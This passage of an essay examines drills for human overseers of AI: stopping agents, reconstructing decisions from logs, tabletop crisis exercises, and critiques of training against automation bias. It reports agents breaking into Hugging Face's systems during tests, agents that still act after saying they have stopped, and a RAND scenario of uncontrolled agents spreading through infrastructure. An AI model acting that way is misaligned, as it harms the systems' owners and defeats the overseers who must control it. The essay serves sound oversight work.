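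3. She corrects the wrong outputs and relies on the right ones, to the point where she and the AI together do better than either alone.

These goals call for different kinds of practice. Practising taking over resembles the drills pilots do for engine failure. Finding errors requires practice on wrong outputs, and the third goal also requires practice at leaving correct ones alone. If an employer tells a regulator only that its overseers have "had training", the regulator can't tell which of these they can do.

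Gaube and colleagues also describe oversight beyond individual cases. While a radiologist corrects a single report, a system designer may watch for a gradual loss of accuracy over many cases, and a compliance officer may use patients' reports to demand that the developer retrain the model. Most experiments on practice concern work like the radiologist's. The designer has to tell a real decline from chance variation, which depends more on statistics than on vigilance, so a drill for radiologists would probably help her little.

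The Dagstuhl participants wanted organisations to evaluate oversight and keep revising it. They suggested measuring, among other things, how well people detect and override wrong outputs. This is closer to a repeat test than anything in the three articles, although it would assess the whole oversight arrangement, not just one person's skill.

### Stopping an agent

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal security tests. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* responds to the incident by proposing a stand-down drill, in which someone tells the agents to stop and the organisation checks that they have stopped all activity and can no longer reach its systems. The article argues that an organisation should not give agents access to its systems until it is sure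 they will obey such an order.

An agent is an AI model plus software, called a harness, that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. If the model replies that it has stopped but the harness still lets it use those tools, the order to stop has failed. The drill therefore has to check the agent's access and activity, not its reply. The article also recommends that organisations test agents working as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what several can do together.

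The drill tests equipment and procedure, and the article reports no results from running it. The drill could not show whether an overseer would have noticed a reason to stop the agents, because it begins after someone has decided to stop them.

An organisation could extend the drill to cover that decision. For example, it could show an operator the activity logs of 20 agents and ask her which ones to stop. Five might be copying files they have no permission to use, and another five doing something unusual that a manager has approved. Stopping all ten would show that she can spot unusual behaviour, but not that she can tell whether it is harmful. The extended drill would also measure how long she takes to decide, which may matter more than how quickly the software stops the agents.

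### Reconstructing one decision

Kostakis Bouzoukas, who works in the technology industry, proposes a different exercise in The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*. In a proof drill, a team picks one recent case that an AI system influenced and reconstructs it from the records. His example is a company that uses AI to prioritise customer complaints, including safety complaints. When an investigator asks why one complaint got a low priority, the company can produce an ethics statement and a chart of responsibilities, but not a record that links the complaint, the system's output, any human review and the final decision.

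The team's file must contain four things:

- a timestamped record of the input, the output, the action taken and any human edits;
- the version of the system in use at the time, with its instructions and main settings;
- the information that shaped the outcome, and where it came from;
- the name of the person responsible for the review, the checks that took place, and the reasons for any later changes.

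Bouzoukas suggests a 72-hour limit as a possible starting point for some kinds of work, though the limit would depend on the risk. If the team fails, he says the organisation should assign someone to fix the problem and then repeat the drill. He doesn't regard a failure as proof of wrongdoing.

This exercise tests records and procedure, and he reports no results either. It fits well with the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. But a complete file may show that a named reviewer approved the output even though she reviewed it badly, for example by spending only four seconds on it or reading the contradictory evidence without taking it in. The reliance drills proposed by Hunter and colleagues address that problem more directly.

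The files could still be useful for training. If investigators later establish that a decision was wrong, the organisation has a real case with a known answer and the records the reviewer could have consulted. It could add such cases to a drill for other staff, along with correct decisions from the same period.

### Talking through a crisis

In a tabletop exercise, people discuss how they would respond to an imagined crisis as it unfolds. RAND, a US research organisation, has published a summary of four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, each with different participants. Playing advisers to the US president, they first faced a massive cyberattack that the government was struggling to trace. About a week later in the game, they learnt that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure.

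The exercise calls for judgement, but participants didn't have to discover that an AI system had gone wrong, as a reviewer of AI output must, because the scenario told them. Their advice would also be hard to score, because such a crisis has no agreed right answer. Repeating the scenario with new people can show where groups disagree, but not whether taking part improved anyone's decisions.

A company could use the same format for a smaller incident, such as its customer-service agent issuing refunds at random at two in the morning. Unlike a test of individual judgement, the discussion may reveal to the staff on duty that only the head of operations can switch the agent off and that nobody has her number.

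### Is training the wrong remedy?

Some critics think organisations should put their effort elsewhere. A legal commentary on Mondaq, a website for articles by lawyers, calls memos telling staff to review carefully "theater". It argues that automation bias is a predictable response to a reliable system, because doubting any particular output feels irrational when an agent is right 99.7 per cent of the time, and colleagues may resent the person who causes delays.

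Instead of memos, the commentary recommends that organisations recheck a random sample of outputs outside the normal queue, so that reviewers can't predict which ones will be rechecked. It also recommends audits that look for cases where the agent got the right answer for the wrong reason, and clear rules for stopping an agent, with enough support from managers that staff expect to use them.

The criticism of memos is fair, since general warnings have achieved little in experiments. But the commentary also claims, without data, that better training can't overcome automation bias. The Berlin experiments suggest that experiencing failures can at least reduce this bias.

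The commentary's main example also points the other way. It blames the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 partly on pilots who had lost the habit of checking the automation for themselves, which sounds like a reason for more practice. (The autopilot had in fact disconnected after the airspeed readings became unreliable, so the pilots were not simply deferring to a machine.)

The best reply to the critics is that their measures also depend on competent people. Random sampling makes an audit fair, for example, but doesn't help the auditor recognise errors. Suppose that the agent makes 10,000 decisions a month, 30 of them wrong, and that reviewers miss 15 of the errors. An auditor who rechecks 1,000 of the approved decisions at random will come across 1.5 of the missed errors on average. If she recognises only half of those, she will find an average of 0.75, and the company will estimate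 that seven or eight errors get through each month when the true number is 15.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 normally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. Separate checks may work better than the two-person crews in Skitka's experiment, who worked together and did no better than individuals. But both checkers see the system's proposed match, and if neither knows how such matches go wrong, they may well make the same mistake.

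Overseers with the authority to stop an AI system also need to know when to stop it. But Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. In that situation, better training would do little more than help them see the problem more clearly.

Extra time for each decision is harder to provide than training because it costs much more. Suppose refund staff each handle 300 proposals a day at 90 seconds each. Giving them 30 more seconds per proposal would require a third more staff. A drill takes each person four hours, which would add only 2.4 seconds per proposal if spread over a month. The low cost is a good reason to try a drill, but it also gives employers a motive to choose one when the problem is that 90 seconds is too short.
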